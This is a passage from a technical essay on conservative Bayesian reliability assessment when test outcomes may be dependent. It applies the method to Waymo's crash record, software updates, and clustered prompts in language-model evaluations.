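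Littlewood and Wright found an example in which 17,921 failure-free tests reduce confidence that the software's failure probability is below 10⁻³ from 99.6% to 66.8%. Their model allows for a faulty oracle, which they assume never reports a failure. The assessor expects good software to have a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so even good software would be expected to fail about seven times in that many tests. The absence of failures therefore raises the probability that the oracle is faulty from 0.6% to 47%.

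Littlewood and Wright found these beliefs by a numerical search and do not say that real experts hold them. The example shows that such a fall in confidence is consistent with the rules of probability, which answers the objection in principle. Whether the fall should worry a real assessor depends on what the 5% doubt is about.

### What perfect dependence stands for

Few people would expect real software to be literally perfectly dependent. Salako and Zhao use perfect dependence to represent reasons why testing might fail to reveal bad software. The operating environment may happen to supply a long series of easy inputs. The program that generates the test cases may contain an error that keeps it from ever choosing the inputs that cause failure. Or the oracle may miss failures. In each case, the continuing successes give little evidence about the failure probability in use.

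These reasons are plausible, but they don't imply that confidence must fall to zero. A faulty oracle passes good software as well as bad, but the worst-case prior assigns the whole 5% to software that misses the bound, as if test defects never occurred with good software.

Suppose instead that the assessor can justify assuming a 5% chance of a useless test whether the software is good or bad. By the same kind of calculation, confidence reaches 95% after about 25,500 tests and peaks at 97% after about 52,000. It then falls back towards its starting value of 75%, but no lower, because, as with the pot, the results of a useless test leave the assessor's beliefs unchanged.

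An assessor can't assume that the two are unrelated. In Littlewood and Wright's example, a misunderstanding in the specification can lead to both bad software and an oracle that accepts the software's mistakes. They think doubts about the specification and the oracle are likely to occur together. A team that wrote the program and the oracle from the same document should therefore take the worst case more seriously than one whose oracle came from an independent source.

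The fall in confidence also matters less if operation continues the test series. A program whose test results are perfectly dependent will keep passing once it has passed. With the prior used above, confidence in the bound is 0.07% after a million successes, yet the chance that the next 10,000 tests also succeed is above 99.99%. The low confidence in the bound is a reason for caution about a fresh start, such as moving from an easy test bench into service, where the outcome may be different. A conservative claim about future operation would need its own worst-case prior. Salako and Zhao suggest studying how doubts about independence affect such claims.

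### Whether weaker dependence has the same effect

Positive dependence ranges from a slight tendency of failures to cluster up to λ = 1. An assessor who assigns it 5% probability may well have mild dependence in mind, but the worst case puts the whole 5% at λ = 1.

Suppose the assessor can rule out values of λ above some limit. In the worst case, dependent software then sits just above b with λ at that limit, and the chance that it fails after a success is about (1 − λ)b. Software at the goal fails with probability ε. Successes favour the good software in the long run if ε is the smaller of the two, which means that

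λ < 1 − ε/b

For the protection system, the limit on λ is 0.9, which corresponds to runs of failures that last ten tests on average. The table shows how changing this limit affects the result when φ2 stays at 0.05. Its values are calculated from the likelihood that Salako and Zhao use.

| Highest λ considered possible | Average run of failures | Tests to reach 95% | Confidence in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
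| 0.5 | 2 | 25,000 | approaches 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 39,400 | approaches 100% |
| 0.89 | 9 | 236,000 | approaches 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | never | about 94% |
| 0.95 | 20 | never | falls to zero |
| 1 | unlimited | never | falls to zero |

Confidence can therefore fall even when dependence is less than perfect, but the dependence must be strong. If λ is limited to 0.95, confidence after a million tests is 9% rather than 0.07%. An assessor who can limit λ to 0.5 needs only about a fifth more tests than under independence.

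The assessor doesn't have to rule out strong dependence completely. Suppose they split the 5%, giving 4.9% to values of λ up to 0.5 and 0.1% to higher values. Confidence then reaches 95% after about 25,400 tests, peaks at 99.5% after about 108,000, and falls back below 95% only after about 368,000. The original result came mostly from leaving the strength of the dependence unstated.

Gunn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about unreliable measurements. If the faulty test still distinguishes slightly between the two possibilities, confidence drops for a while, then recovers and approaches certainty as the weak evidence accumulates.

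A limit on λ must be justified carefully, though, because the same parameter governs runs of failures and runs of successes. Past failures that came in short bursts would suggest a low λ. They would be evidence against some of the reasons for misleading successes, but not against the possibility that the oracle misses failures altogether. Justifying the limit requires evidence against each of these reasons.

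### Evidence that would remove the fall

A tester who stops at the peak, after 36,000 successes, can report 90% confidence but has learned nothing about whether the tests could have revealed bad software. Salako and Zhao conclude that the assessor must rule out problems that "masquerade" as failure-free operation and include the results of that work in the assessment.

Engineers could test the oracle by feeding it outputs they know are wrong and counting how many it catches. They could check the test cases by comparing the generator's output with records of real demands and confirming that known difficult conditions appear as often as they should. Both checks would reduce φ2. A different team could also write the oracle from a separate specification, which would make bad software and a faulty oracle less likely to occur together.

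In the protection-system example, these checks must bring φ2 below about 2.3% before 95% confidence is possible, and below about 0.36% for 99%. An assessor who cannot get φ2 that low needs evidence that dependence is weak, or that the software may be fault-free.

Resetting the system and choosing a new demand at random before every test would remove the most obvious causes of dependence. Dividing a long series of tests into a few separate ones helps much less. If outcomes within a series are perfectly dependent, each series counts as only one test. Software with a probability of failure just above the bound would then pass a single series of 100,000 tests with probability 99.99%, and 100 separate series of 1,000 tests with probability 99%.

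The test results can also rule out perfect dependence. A perfectly dependent program fails either every test or none, so one failure among many successes shows that the dependence is not perfect, although the assessor must then account for that failure.

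## Isolated and consecutive failures when tests may be dependent

A failure might help a reliability claim as well as harm it. When no test fails, the possibility that the tests are perfectly dependent eventually lowers confidence in the claim, and one failure among many successes rules that possibility out. The effect of failures depends on how many occur and whether they are isolated or consecutive.

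A theorem in the second paper by Salako and Zhao describes the priors that give the lowest confidence in a required bound b after n tests with s failures, r of them consecutive. The assessor states the same beliefs as for failure-free tests, plus the lower limit p_l.

### Finding the worst case

The prior now has to cover pairs of values, one for the failure probability x and one for the dependence parameter λ. The pairs fall into seven groups under the assessor's beliefs. Six of them depend on whether x is at most ε, between ε and b, or above b, and on whether λ is larger or smaller than x. The seventh contains every pair in which λ equals x, which means the tests are independent.

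Salako and Zhao prove that a prior with at most seven points is enough to reach the lowest confidence. Their proof relies on the likelihood having a single peak. Moving a point with x below b away from the peak lowers confidence because it makes the record less likely under acceptable software, and moving a point with x above b towards the peak also lowers confidence.

For a long record that ends in success, the peak lies near x = s/n and λ = r/s. As successes accumulate, s/n drops from above b to below ε and the worst-case points shift, so the solution takes several forms in turn. The set of forms depends on whether r = 0 or r > 0.

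Once the points are fixed, the probability must be divided among them without contradicting the assessor's beliefs. This is a linear fractional programming problem, because confidence is a ratio of two weighted sums. A computer could solve it for each n, but Salako and Zhao derived the division analytically.

### Why failures in a row cost more

If tests are independent, two adjacent failures have a probability of about x², the same as two failures far apart. If failures cluster, the software enters a run with probability of about x(1 − λ), fails again with probability λ, and then leaves the run with probability 1 − λ. The probability of the pair is therefore about

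x(1 − λ)λ(1 − λ)

This probability contains only one factor of x. For software with x = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.5, it is 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, or 1,250 times the probability under independence. Two separate failures would need two runs, each ending after one failure. Their probability is about x²(1 − λ)⁴, which for λ = 0.5 is a sixteenth of its value under independence.

Suppose an assessor knows that x is 10⁻⁴ and gives a 5% probability to λ = 0.5 and 95% to independence. Two adjacent failures raise the 5% to about 98.5%, and two separate ones lower it to about 0.3%. (This ignores the successes, which make little difference in a short record.)

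Clustering also weakens the evidence from later successes, as it does in a failure-free record. With λ = 0.5, two successes provide as much evidence as one did under independence.

The earlier driving example shows the size of the combined effect. With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻¹⁰, p_l = 10⁻¹⁵ and b = 10⁻⁸, the assessor needed 1.7 billion miles after one fatal accident if the miles were independent. Now suppose φ2 is 0.05, φ1 is zero, and the assessor can rule out any λ above 0.5.

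After an accident, the worst case puts θ on independent cars at the lower limit and φ2 on cars just beyond the bound with λ = 0.5. The remaining 5% belongs to independent cars just beyond the bound, which the successes rule out much sooner. The Klotz likelihood then gives, for confidence c,

n ≈ {ln[φ2c / (θ(1 − c))] + (s − r) ln[(1 − λ)²b/p_l] + r ln(λ/p_l)} / [(1 − λ)b]

These are the distances it gives for 95% confidence, with the failure-free distance worked out separately:

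| Fatal accidents | Independence certain | φ2 = 0.05, λ at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 million | 106 million |
| One | 1.69 billion | 2.96 billion |
| Two, apart | 3.30 billion | 5.90 billion |
| Two in a row | 3.30 billion | 9.73 billion |
| Three, all apart | 4.91 billion | 8.85 billion |
| Three, two of them in a row | 4.91 billion | 12.7 billion |
| Three in a row | 4.91 billion | 16.5 billion |

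An isolated accident adds about 2.9 billion miles, and one directly after another accident adds about 6.8 billion. A car at the lower limit has an accident with probability 10⁻¹⁵, even if it has just had one. If a car's failures cluster, the first accident is rare, but the probability of another directly after it is one half. A second accident directly after the first is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim than an isolated one.

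### The published driving example

Salako and Zhao used the same values of ε, p_l and b, which they took from Zhao and colleagues. They chose a lower limit above zero because they expect a driverless car's software to fail occasionally, since it uses imperfect machine learning for a complicated task. They treat each mile as one test and acknowledge that this is a coarse model of continuous driving. They leave open whether a model in which failures can occur at any moment would change the conclusions.

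They plotted confidence against distance for several combinations of s, r, φ1 and φ2. More accidents required more miles, and so did having more consecutive accidents among the same total. When there were no accidents, doubt about independence eventually lowered confidence, as Salako and Zhao had found earlier with fully specified priors. All the curves for records with accidents rose towards 100%.

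Salako and Zhao then varied the beliefs and the bound for records with only a few failures. Making b ten times larger reduced the number of tests needed by a similar factor. The reduction is nearly the same for independent tests. After one accident, a bound of 10⁻⁷ requires about 190 million miles, compared with 1.69 billion for 10⁻⁸. This is slightly less than a tenfold reduction because a single accident counts more heavily against the weaker claim.

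A tenfold increase in ε made no visible difference. This agrees with the result for independent tests, where a failure usually moves θ from ε to the lower limit. But each extra failure shifted the curve a long way.

The probability of negative dependence, φ1, also had no visible effect when all the failures were isolated. Salako and Zhao suggest that this may be because the record switches only a few times between success and failure. A more definite reason is that negative dependence hardly changes the likelihood. At x = 10⁻⁸, going from independence to the strongest negative dependence changes the probability of an isolated failure by only about two parts in 100 million.

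The value of φ1 matters more when failures are consecutive, because software with λ = 0 never fails twice in a row. In the worst case, some of the software that meets the goal has λ = 0 and could not have produced the record, so the support for the claim falls from θ to θ − φ1. The effect is small unless φ1 is close to θ. In the table above, setting φ1 to 0.05 would add about 11 million miles to the 9.73 billion for two accidents in a row.

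Changes in φ2 had a much clearer effect. With isolated failures, a larger φ2 required more tests, but with consecutive failures, confidence stayed practically at zero once φ2 reached 1 − θ. At that level, all the software beyond the bound can have clustered failures, and clustering is the easiest explanation for a run of failures.

### When no number of successes is enough

Some combinations of beliefs reduce confidence to exactly zero after a failure, however many successes follow. Salako and Zhao give two conditions:

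- φ2 is at least θ and the failures are isolated.
- φ1 is at least θ and some failures are consecutive.

The reason lies in the likelihood, which contains the factors λʳ and (1 − λ)ˢ⁻ʳ for a record that begins and ends with a success. If φ2 is at least θ, the assessor's beliefs allow all the software that meets the goal to have λ = 1. The factor (1 − λ)ˢ⁻ʳ is then zero for a record that contains both successes and failures. Only software that misses the goal could then have produced the record, and in the worst case all of it lies beyond b.

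If φ1 is at least θ, all the software that meets the goal can instead have λ = 0. Such software can fail, but not twice in a row, so λʳ is zero whenever r is above zero. Isolated failures leave this factor at 1, so the condition on φ1 applies only to consecutive failures.

The condition on φ2 applies to both isolated and consecutive failures, because a run of failures of any length must end before the next success, and at λ = 1 a run never ends. The paper states the condition for isolated failures in the main text and for consecutive failures in an appendix caption.

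An assessor could easily meet this condition without noticing. For example, someone assessing control software that repeats a calculation many times a second might be 95% sure that failures cluster and 90% sure that the software meets its goal. Both beliefs are reasonable, but they make φ2 larger than θ, so a single failure permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero.

The cause is similar to that of the earlier problem with a lower limit of zero, where one failure ruled out all fault-free software. Here the assessor has said that failures probably cluster but has not ruled out endless runs of failures. Any justified upper limit below 1 on λ removes the problem, because acceptable software can then produce an isolated failure. The condition on φ1 should arise much less often, since assessors seldom have reason to expect negative dependence.

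Salako and Zhao advise assessors in these situations to get stronger evidence, before they begin testing, that the system is reliable. Evidence about how long runs can last would also help and may be easier to obtain.

### Whether a failure can help

Salako and Zhao also report that a test record with a few failures can justify more confidence than one with none. A failure followed by a success rules out software with λ = 1, so the worst case must use a smaller λ.

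They then argue that confidence approaches 100% as successes accumulate. An isolated failure may at first suggest poor software with negatively dependent tests. As successes accumulate, a low failure probability becomes the more likely explanation because, they reason, dependence in either direction should have produced more failures by then. They make a similar argument for consecutive failures.

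The result for isolated failures requires only that φ2 is no more than θ. This condition is much weaker than the one for failure-free records, where any φ2 above zero eventually lowers confidence unless there is some chance that the software is fault-free. If the result were right, one failure would remove the need to show that strong dependence is very unlikely.

The argument works for any fixed λ that is not too close to 1. Poor software with that λ continues to produce runs of failures, so a long enough series of successes makes such software unlikely. But a conservative assessor has to find the worst λ again for each n, and this worst λ moves back towards 1 as the record grows.

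### A check with one isolated failure

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, checks the limit for one isolated failure using a prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs. Any such prior is enough, because the lowest possible confidence cannot be higher than the confidence it gives.

For a record that begins and ends with a success, s = 1 and r = 0. When x is small, the likelihood is very nearly

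L(x, λ) ≈ x(1 − λ)² e^(−(1 − λ)nx)

The prior puts θ on independent software at the goal, where x and λ both equal ε. It puts φ2 just above b, with

λ = 1 − 2/(nb)

The remaining probability is placed on independent software with x just above b. If φ1 is above zero but no more than θ, it can come from software at the goal with λ very slightly below x, which changes almost nothing. For the clustered software, λ takes the value that maximises the likelihood at x = b, provided that n is more than 2/b.

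The likelihoods of the record at the three points are approximately

- εe^(−nε) for software at the goal
- 4e⁻²/(n²b) for clustered software beyond the bound
- be^(−nb) for independent software beyond the bound.

The last of these soon becomes negligible. The first also falls exponentially, though more slowly, while the second falls only in proportion to 1/n². For any φ2 above zero, clustered software therefore eventually becomes a far better explanation than software at the goal. Confidence under this prior tends to zero, and so does the lowest confidence.

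The driving example shows where this happens. It uses θ = 0.9, φ2 = 0.05, ε = 10⁻¹⁰, p_l = 10⁻¹⁵ and b = 10⁻⁸, with no limit on λ below 1. The most unfavourable prior moves θ from ε to p_l when the record is less likely at p_l, which holds up to about 115 billion miles. The table compares one isolated accident with no accidents under the same beliefs.

| Miles | Confidence, no accidents | Confidence, one accident |
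|---|---|---|
| 1.69 billion | 93.8% | 0.09% |
| 10 billion | 86.9% | 3.2% |
| 37 billion | 31% | 31% |
| 50 billion | 10.8% | 45% |
| 100 billion | 0.08% | 77% |
| 115 billion | 0.02% | 81.5% |
| 150 billion | below 0.001% | 19% |
| 200 billion | below 0.001% | 0.3% |

A failure can therefore leave the assessor with more confidence than no failure would, but in this example only after about 37 billion miles. At that point, confidence is about 31% with or without an accident. With one accident, it then rises to a maximum of about 82% before falling, so it never returns to the assessor's initial 90%.

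At 115 billion miles, a single accident is unlikely under either explanation. A car at the lower limit has about a 0.012% chance of exactly one accident. A clustered car just beyond the bound would average about 1,150 accidents, in roughly two runs of 576 each. It has a 27% chance of starting only one run, and a 1-in-576 chance that the run ends after a single accident. Its chance of exactly one accident is therefore about 0.047%, four times that of the car at the lower limit. Confidence is still above 80% only because the prior gave the car at the lower limit eighteen times as much weight.

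### Where the published result differs

This contradicts the published curves, which approach 100% once there are failures. The stated limit is wrong if φ2 is above zero and λ can be arbitrarily close to 1. It would be right if φ2 were zero, because successes would then rule out all the software beyond the bound faster than the software at the goal.

The conditions on the published priors suggest how the difference arose. For isolated failures, Salako and Zhao give one form of the worst case when φ2 is at most θ and φ1 is at most 1 − θ, the conditions needed to place all the positively dependent software within the goal and all the negatively dependent software beyond the bound. If the positively dependent software has λ = 1, it cannot produce an isolated failure, so the support for the claim falls from θ to θ − φ2.

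That is the worst division of the probability at first. With the values above, it stops being the worst after about 270 million miles, when confidence is still only about one in 100,000. From then on, putting φ2 beyond the bound lowers confidence more, where clustering explains both the single failure and the long series of successes.

The two divisions lead to very different conclusions. If φ2 stays within the goal, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 1.69 billion miles, only 6 million more than under independence. At the same distance, the prior in the check gives only 0.09% confidence. After one accident, doubt about independence can therefore leave almost no confidence in the claim in the worst case, whereas the published solution would suggest that this doubt hardly matters.

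Salako and Zhao also cite the driving curves as a case in which further evidence makes claims based on independence less optimistic. Given the check, an assessor who cannot limit λ can no longer rely on this. The check does not affect their results for failure-free tests, or the two conditions for zero confidence, which follow directly from the likelihood.

The disagreement grows with more failures. Under the same beliefs, confidence after two isolated accidents peaks at about 52%, at 230 billion miles. After two accidents in a row, it never exceeds about two in 100 trillion. This is because two accidents in a row require only one rare event in the clustered car, but two in the car at the lower limit, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵.

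The check also shows no sharp change when φ2 reaches 1 − θ (0.1 in this example), where the paper reports practically no confidence after consecutive failures. Reducing φ2 from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly doubles the odds in favour of the claim, but they remain close to zero.

### What a limit on dependence would change

A car is very unlikely to have fatal accidents in 576 successive miles. The worst case includes this possibility only because the assessor set no limit on λ. Setting a limit helps here, as it did for failure-free tests.

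These are the distances needed for 95% confidence after one isolated accident, still with φ2 = 0.05:

| Highest λ considered possible | Average run of accidents | Miles to reach 95% | Confidence in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.96 billion | approaches 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.6 billion | approaches 100% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.6 billion | about 99.9% |
| 1 | unlimited | never | falls to zero |

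As with failure-free tests, confidence approaches 100% if the limit on λ is below 1 − ε/b, which is 0.99 here. With such a limit, confidence can recover after a failure, as Salako and Zhao say. The distance still depends heavily on the limit, and is almost four times as long when runs are allowed to average ten accidents instead of two.

A low limit seems easy to defend for fatal accidents, since a car seldom drives another mile after one. It is harder to defend for control software tested one cycle at a time, because the software's inputs may stay in a faulty region for many cycles.

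Isolated failures are evidence against long runs of failures. Under the Klotz model, a run ends after one failure with probability 1 − λ. If λ were 0.5 or more, the chance that five runs would all end after one failure would be at most about 3%. Five isolated failures therefore support an upper limit of 0.5 on λ at a classical confidence level of about 97%, while one isolated failure supports a limit of 0.97 at the same level.

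Safety-critical software rarely produces five serious failures during testing. Even if it did, an assessor who used them both to set the limit and to update the prior would count them twice. Less serious failures may be common enough to show how long runs of failures last, but they help only if they cluster in the same way as the dangerous ones. Otherwise, the limit has to come from knowledge of the system, such as how long its inputs can stay in one region or whether a restart clears data damaged by a failure.

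## What the counts support for driverless cars and AI models

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that the cars match that rate, at a classical confidence level of 95%, takes 275 million miles without a death. Showing that they are 20% safer takes many more miles, because the two rates are so close. Zhao and colleagues give RAND's figure for this as about 5 billion miles, in which cars that are 20% safer would have about 43 fatal accidents.

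These distances once seemed unattainable. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, had offered the US Congress 1.4 million miles of road tests as evidence. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) gives its total at the end of 2025 as 170 million. At the average pace since then, Waymo would have passed 275 million early in July.

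### Fatal crashes per mile

The classical upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is the rate at which a record at least this good would have a 5% chance of occurring. For 271.3 million miles, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile with no fatal crashes, 1.75 × 10⁻⁸ with one, 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ with two and 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ with three.

For a fair comparison, the human crash rate must use the same unit as the driverless rate. RAND counted deaths, but some crashes kill several people, and many involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it compares its rate with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's.

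In 2023, American roads had 37,654 fatal crashes and 40,901 deaths, or 1.16 fatal crashes and 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's rate counts each vehicle involved in a fatal crash. Fatal crashes involve slightly more than 1.5 vehicles on average, so the comparable national rate is roughly 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is well below the national rate if Waymo has had no fatal crashes, about equal to it with one, and above it with two.

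The national rate is only a rough standard. Waymo advises against using it because crash rates vary so much from place to place, and nearly all the driving in its comparison is on city streets rather than freeways or country roads.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It does report that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is a 95% reduction, which implies three crashes against an expected 58. With three crashes, the upper bound is 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, about a seventh of the human rate for such crashes, 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. The mileage therefore strongly supports a claim about serious crashes but does not settle the claim about deaths.

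Rates of more frequent events are even easier to estimate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo robotaxis and human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

### Which crashes count as failures

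At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by June 2026. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first fatal collision to January 2025, in San Francisco. The other happened in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. Waymo's published rates imply that two of its three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which is consistent with where the two deaths occurred.

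An empty Waymo in Tempe was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another car struck the rider and drove away, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Waymo's report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists its car's speed as 8 mph.

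This crash counts as a failure if a failure is any fatal crash involving the car, but probably not if it is a death that the driving software caused. If investigators also clear the software in the San Francisco crash, the count drops to zero and the upper bound halves, from 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. That lower bound would need to be compared with a human rate that counts only fatal crashes the driver caused, because the current human rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own.

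The counting rules can also leave out a crash that the software contributed to. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, and the company's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which its vehicle made contact with something, because police records leave out human-driven vehicles that were not hit.

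Understanding AI sorted 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24, someone ran into the Waymo from another direction. In two, including the freeway crash, the Waymo was not hit, and in the remaining four, responsibility was mixed or unclear. In an earlier review, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes*, Understanding AI judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault came from a detached wheel, which is a failure of the car but not of its software.

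Even a careful definition leaves some crashes hard to classify. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. The crash falls outside the current record, which ends in June, but anyone who extends the record will have to classify it. An assessor should choose the classification rule before seeing the crashes, for the same reason that prior beliefs must be set before seeing the results.

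### The worst-case bounds for the same mileage

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is far more sensitive to the count. The table gives the strictest bound that each method supports with 95% confidence after 271.3 million miles. Both CBI columns use a prior confidence of θ = 0.9. One uses the earlier driving example's goal of 10⁻¹⁰ and lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, and the other uses a goal of 5 × 10⁻⁹ and a lower limit of 10⁻⁹.

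| Fatal crashes counted | Classical | CBI, lower limit 10⁻¹⁵ | CBI, lower limit 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

With a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, the first crash weakens the claim by a factor of 24, from a sixth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. With a limit of 10⁻⁹, the crash weakens the claim by less than a factor of two.

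The higher limit is easy to defend if every fatal crash counts, because even a perfect driver sometimes gets hit while waiting at a red light. An assessor could estimate it from how often human-driven cars are in fatal crashes while standing still. This argument doesn't apply to deaths caused by the software, so the limit for those has to be much lower. The definition of a failure therefore affects the prior beliefs as well as the count, and an assessor has to use the same definition for the count and the lower limit.

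The number of consecutive failures, r, is harder to interpret for a fleet. The two known deaths were eight months apart in different cities, so r is zero in any sensible ordering. But thousands of cars drive at once, so their miles have no single order. They also run the same software, so one fault can affect many cars together. In early April 2026, the robotaxis of Apollo Go, a Chinese service, stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. If each crash involved a different car, no car had two failures in a row, and r counted car by car would not reflect the cluster.

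### Software updates during the record

The calculations so far treat 271.3 million miles as the record of one system, although Waymo changed its software many times over those miles. Waymo pools the releases because splitting the mileage would leave too little for each one. It adds that most of the miles are recent, with more than half driven after September 2025. It relies on a separate internal review to decide whether each new release is safe.

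Zhao and colleagues worked out how much an old version's fatality-free miles can support confidence in its successor. The assessor holds the usual beliefs about the old version and assigns a probability φ to the new version being no worse. In the worst case, the remaining probability, 1 − φ, falls on the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the required bound, and no amount of fatality-free driving by the old version is evidence against that.

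Their formula gives the further fatality-free miles that the new version needs for 95% confidence in a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, with θ = 0.9 and an engineering goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰:

| Probability that the new version is no worse | After 69 million old miles | After 271 million old miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | none |
| 95% | 73 million | 22 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 162 million |

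The 69 million miles are just enough for the old version to reach 95% confidence. If an assessor has only 80% confidence in the update, quadrupling the old version's mileage reduces the miles the new version needs by only 15 million, because most of the doubt is about the update. If φ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence is zero however far either version drives.

A very long record for the old version can weaken the case for the new one. At φ = 99%, the new version again needs miles of its own once the old one has driven more than about 14 billion miles without a death. A car at the goal would be expected to have had one or two fatal accidents by then, so an almost perfect old version paired with a bad new one explains the record better. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. It has the same cause as the fall in confidence after a long series of successes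 in tests that may be dependent.

The theorem applies only if neither version has had a failure, and Waymo's record meets that condition only if "failure" is defined to exclude both deaths. A death that the software did cause would probably lead to a redesign, which Zhao and colleagues warn in an earlier paper could make the old data obsolete.

A high φ needs evidence, even for a release meant to improve safety. Waymo robotaxis had driven past school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company said its corrective software was fully in place by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. No collisions were reported, but the case still supports Littlewood and Wright's decision to give a repair no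 credit until there is evidence of its effect.

### What an incomplete record does to confidence

Crash records often lack the details needed to sort failures by kind. Tesla, for instance, removes the description of what happened from the reports it sends to NHTSA. In their 2026 study of the driving monitor described earlier, Salako and Muhammad asked whether assessors can safely treat all failures alike if they then use a conservative method.

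One test is one decision by the monitor. If P is the probability of a needless intervention and Q that of a missed danger, the claim is that P + Q is at most b. If the record has k₁ needless interventions and k₂ missed dangers, its likelihood is

P^k₁ Q^k₂ (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

If the record gives only the total number of failures, the likelihood is the usual one for independent tests, with x = P + Q. The paper's four theorems cover records that list failures by kind and records that don't, each with either one lower limit for the total or a separate limit for each kind.

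To produce a detailed record, engineers must store what the monitor received and what it did for every decision, then establish what it should have done. If it allowed the movement, they can usually tell from later sensor data whether that was right. If it intervened, a safe stop doesn't prove that stopping was necessary, so they have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. Finally, they keep only decisions made in one set of conditions, such as dry city streets in daylight within a narrow range of speeds.

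All four theorems give the same confidence until the first failure, because without failures both likelihoods reduce to (1 − P − Q)ⁿ. With the single lower limit for the total described earlier, one failure of a known kind permanently reduces confidence to zero.

Separate limits don't remove the problem. Salako and Muhammad illustrate their method with an invented log of 50,000 decisions and four failures, two of each kind. The table applies their theorems to logs of that size, with 90% prior confidence in a goal of 10⁻⁴, a lower limit of 10⁻⁹ for each kind of failure, and a required bound of 1.1 × 10⁻³. (The goal and limits come from another example in the paper.)

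| What the log shows | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| Four failures, kinds not recorded | 98.7% |
| Two of each kind | 98.7% |
| Three of one kind, one of the other | 97.9% |
| Four of the same kind | 3.2% |

If all four failures were missed dangers, the worst case for a good monitor is one that almost never misses a danger but often intervenes needlessly. That monitor should have made about five needless interventions in 50,000 decisions, but the log has none. A bad monitor that only misses dangers fits the log far better. An assessor who doesn't know which kinds of failure occurred could therefore report 98.7% when the stated beliefs support only 3.2%.

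This is because, for any one prior, confidence based on the total is a weighted average of the confidence for each possible split, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those values. Salako and Muhammad cite a similar finding by Popov, who compared two assessments of a driverless car. The CBI assessment, which ignored the car's operating modes, was not always more cautious than an ordinary Bayesian assessment that included them.

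They also let each decision depend on the one before. Their extended model has three states, one for success and one for each of the two kinds of failure, and the assessor states a probability that the decisions are independent. In their failure-free example, every assessor with some doubt about independence became more confident at first and then less confident, as in the simpler Klotz model.

The study assumes that the engineers classify every decision correctly. It doesn't account for wrong labels, uncertain counts and near misses, which are common in real crash data. It also gives no way to convert errors per decision into crashes per mile, so its figures can't be compared with Waymo's.

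### Tests of AI models

The same arithmetic applies to a language model if one prompt, or one whole task, counts as a test. With 3,000 independent prompts and no failures, the classical 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1%. In practice, though, prompts are rarely independent or representative.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, or run the same prompt several times. Such a group is a cluster, because its members tend to succeed or fail together. If the 3,000 prompts come from 300 templates with ten versions each, and all the versions of a template always have the same outcome, there are really only 300 tests, and the upper bound is 1%. Weaker dependence has a smaller effect. In general, clusters of m prompts whose outcomes have a correlation ρ reduce the effective number of tests from n to about

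n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 810 independent ones. Repeated runs of one prompt measure how reliably the model handles that prompt but give no evidence about prompts left out of the test.

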